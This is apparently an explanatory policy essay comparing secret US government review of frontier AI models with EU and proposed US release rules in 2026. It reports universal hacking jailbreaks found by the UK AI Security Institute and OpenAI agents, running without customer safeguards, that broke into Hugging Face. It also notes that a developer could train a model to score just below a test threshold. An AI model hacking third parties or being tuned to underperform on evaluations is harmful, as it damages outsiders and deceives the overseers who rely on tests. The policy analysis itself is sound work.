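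The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones. The US government approved the general release anyway, although a much narrower jailbreak had contributed to its order against Fable 5 a month earlier. The government may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, such as its reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both companies.

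Choosing the customers also did not restrict OpenAI's own use of the model. On 27 June, the day after the preview began, the company's monitoring flagged the agents that later broke into Hugging Face. Some of those agents ran on Sol, without the safeguards that customers got.

### The August framework

In August, the White House finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the framework's 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used the model.

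Limiting employees' access addresses a risk that the GPT-5.6 preview did not address. But it also produces less evidence about the model, because staff are usually the first to find faults during ordinary work, and few of them use the model for a month. A developer could gather more evidence by letting staff use the model widely before the review, but it would then lose much of the protection.

The framework excludes open models, which is odd from a safety point of view. Developers of open models can't recall published weights, so they have the most to gain from finding faults before release. The exclusion matters less while the strongest models are closed. Many of the best open models also come from China, where a voluntary American scheme would have little effect.

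Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let companies photograph or scan the final document, so participants were relying largely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

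### Arguments for a government role

Supporters of a government role argue that the government knows things a developer doesn't. The NSA may know which networks a foreign state is trying to enter and which hacking skills that state lacks, and so which abilities in a new model would matter most. It can't share all of this with a company. Microsoft has made a similar argument for testing by government institutes. This argument supports giving the government early access and a chance to warn the developer. It supports letting officials choose customers less strongly, unless they know something about a particular customer.

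Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for a government to choose the first users. Suppose that launching two weeks early would earn a developer $50 million but expose hospitals and other outsiders to $80 million of expected damage. A developer that doesn't have to pay for that damage has a reason to launch early. Democratic senators cite the attack on Hugging Face in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) and write that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities.

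### Arguments against

The same senators call the administration's approach ad hoc and unpredictable. They argue that it encourages companies to adopt open-weight models from China, which Washington can't suddenly cut off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States now has an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan also report that critics fear that, with no published criteria or appeal process, officials could favour some companies over others.

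A White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A better reason to keep the hacking test itself secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can contest it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

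Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry that large companies with closed models will shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were at the August meeting, along with some smaller companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Many less advanced developers will probably never face a review, so for now they mainly lose the chance to influence the rules and prepare for them.

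OpenAI's complaint that delay hurts defenders is only partly convincing. Postponing a general release also holds back attackers, so it mainly hurts defenders who are left off the list of partners. A public timetable and a quick way for defenders to apply would solve much of this problem.

### Other rules on early access

European rules leave the choice of first users mostly to the developer, while some American proposals would let the government veto the release. Targeted News Service published Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes that bill and the SAFE AI Act.

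| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing compulsory; developers can offer up to 30 days' access and choose partners with the government | In force; framework finished in August |
| EU code of practice | Signatories assess and reduce serious risks, with staged access as one possible measure | In use, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, real-world testing | An approved plan and, usually, participants' consent | Applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |
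| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harm to third parties | Discussion draft |

Under the EU code, a developer can choose a closed beta, vetted access or no staging, as long as it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are mandatory. The Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or recall a model, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines. Developers therefore have published rules and a way to appeal, which critics say the American process lacks.

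The Act's rules on real-world testing apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A developer that wants to try one on real people before selling it must submit a plan to a national authority. The developer can generally go ahead if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

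That last condition suits a hiring tool, because a company can reconsider an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. It would be much harder to meet for a hacking model, since nobody can reverse a break-in. The provisions also protect the people in the test better than they protect outsiders, and they would not normally cover the first release of a general chatbot.

American lawmakers have several times proposed approval before release. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to join a federal evaluation programme before deploying advanced models commercially (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A Senate draft from September 2026 would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would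 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would both create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but neither would override stronger state laws.

The effect of the MONITOR Act's approval rule would depend heavily on what counts as a release. If a closed beta with 1,000 users needed approval, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before it had any evidence from ordinary users. If only a general release needed approval, the regulator could use evidence from the beta, but nobody would have reviewed the beta. Approving each stage separately would avoid both problems, though it would take more of the regulator's time.

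The SAFE AI Act would do more to address dangers that arise before release. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to continue the tests after the first warning on 27 June. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation. That would give developers a financial reason to contain a model even when no customer has access to it. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from a government-reviewed preview to general release in 13 days.
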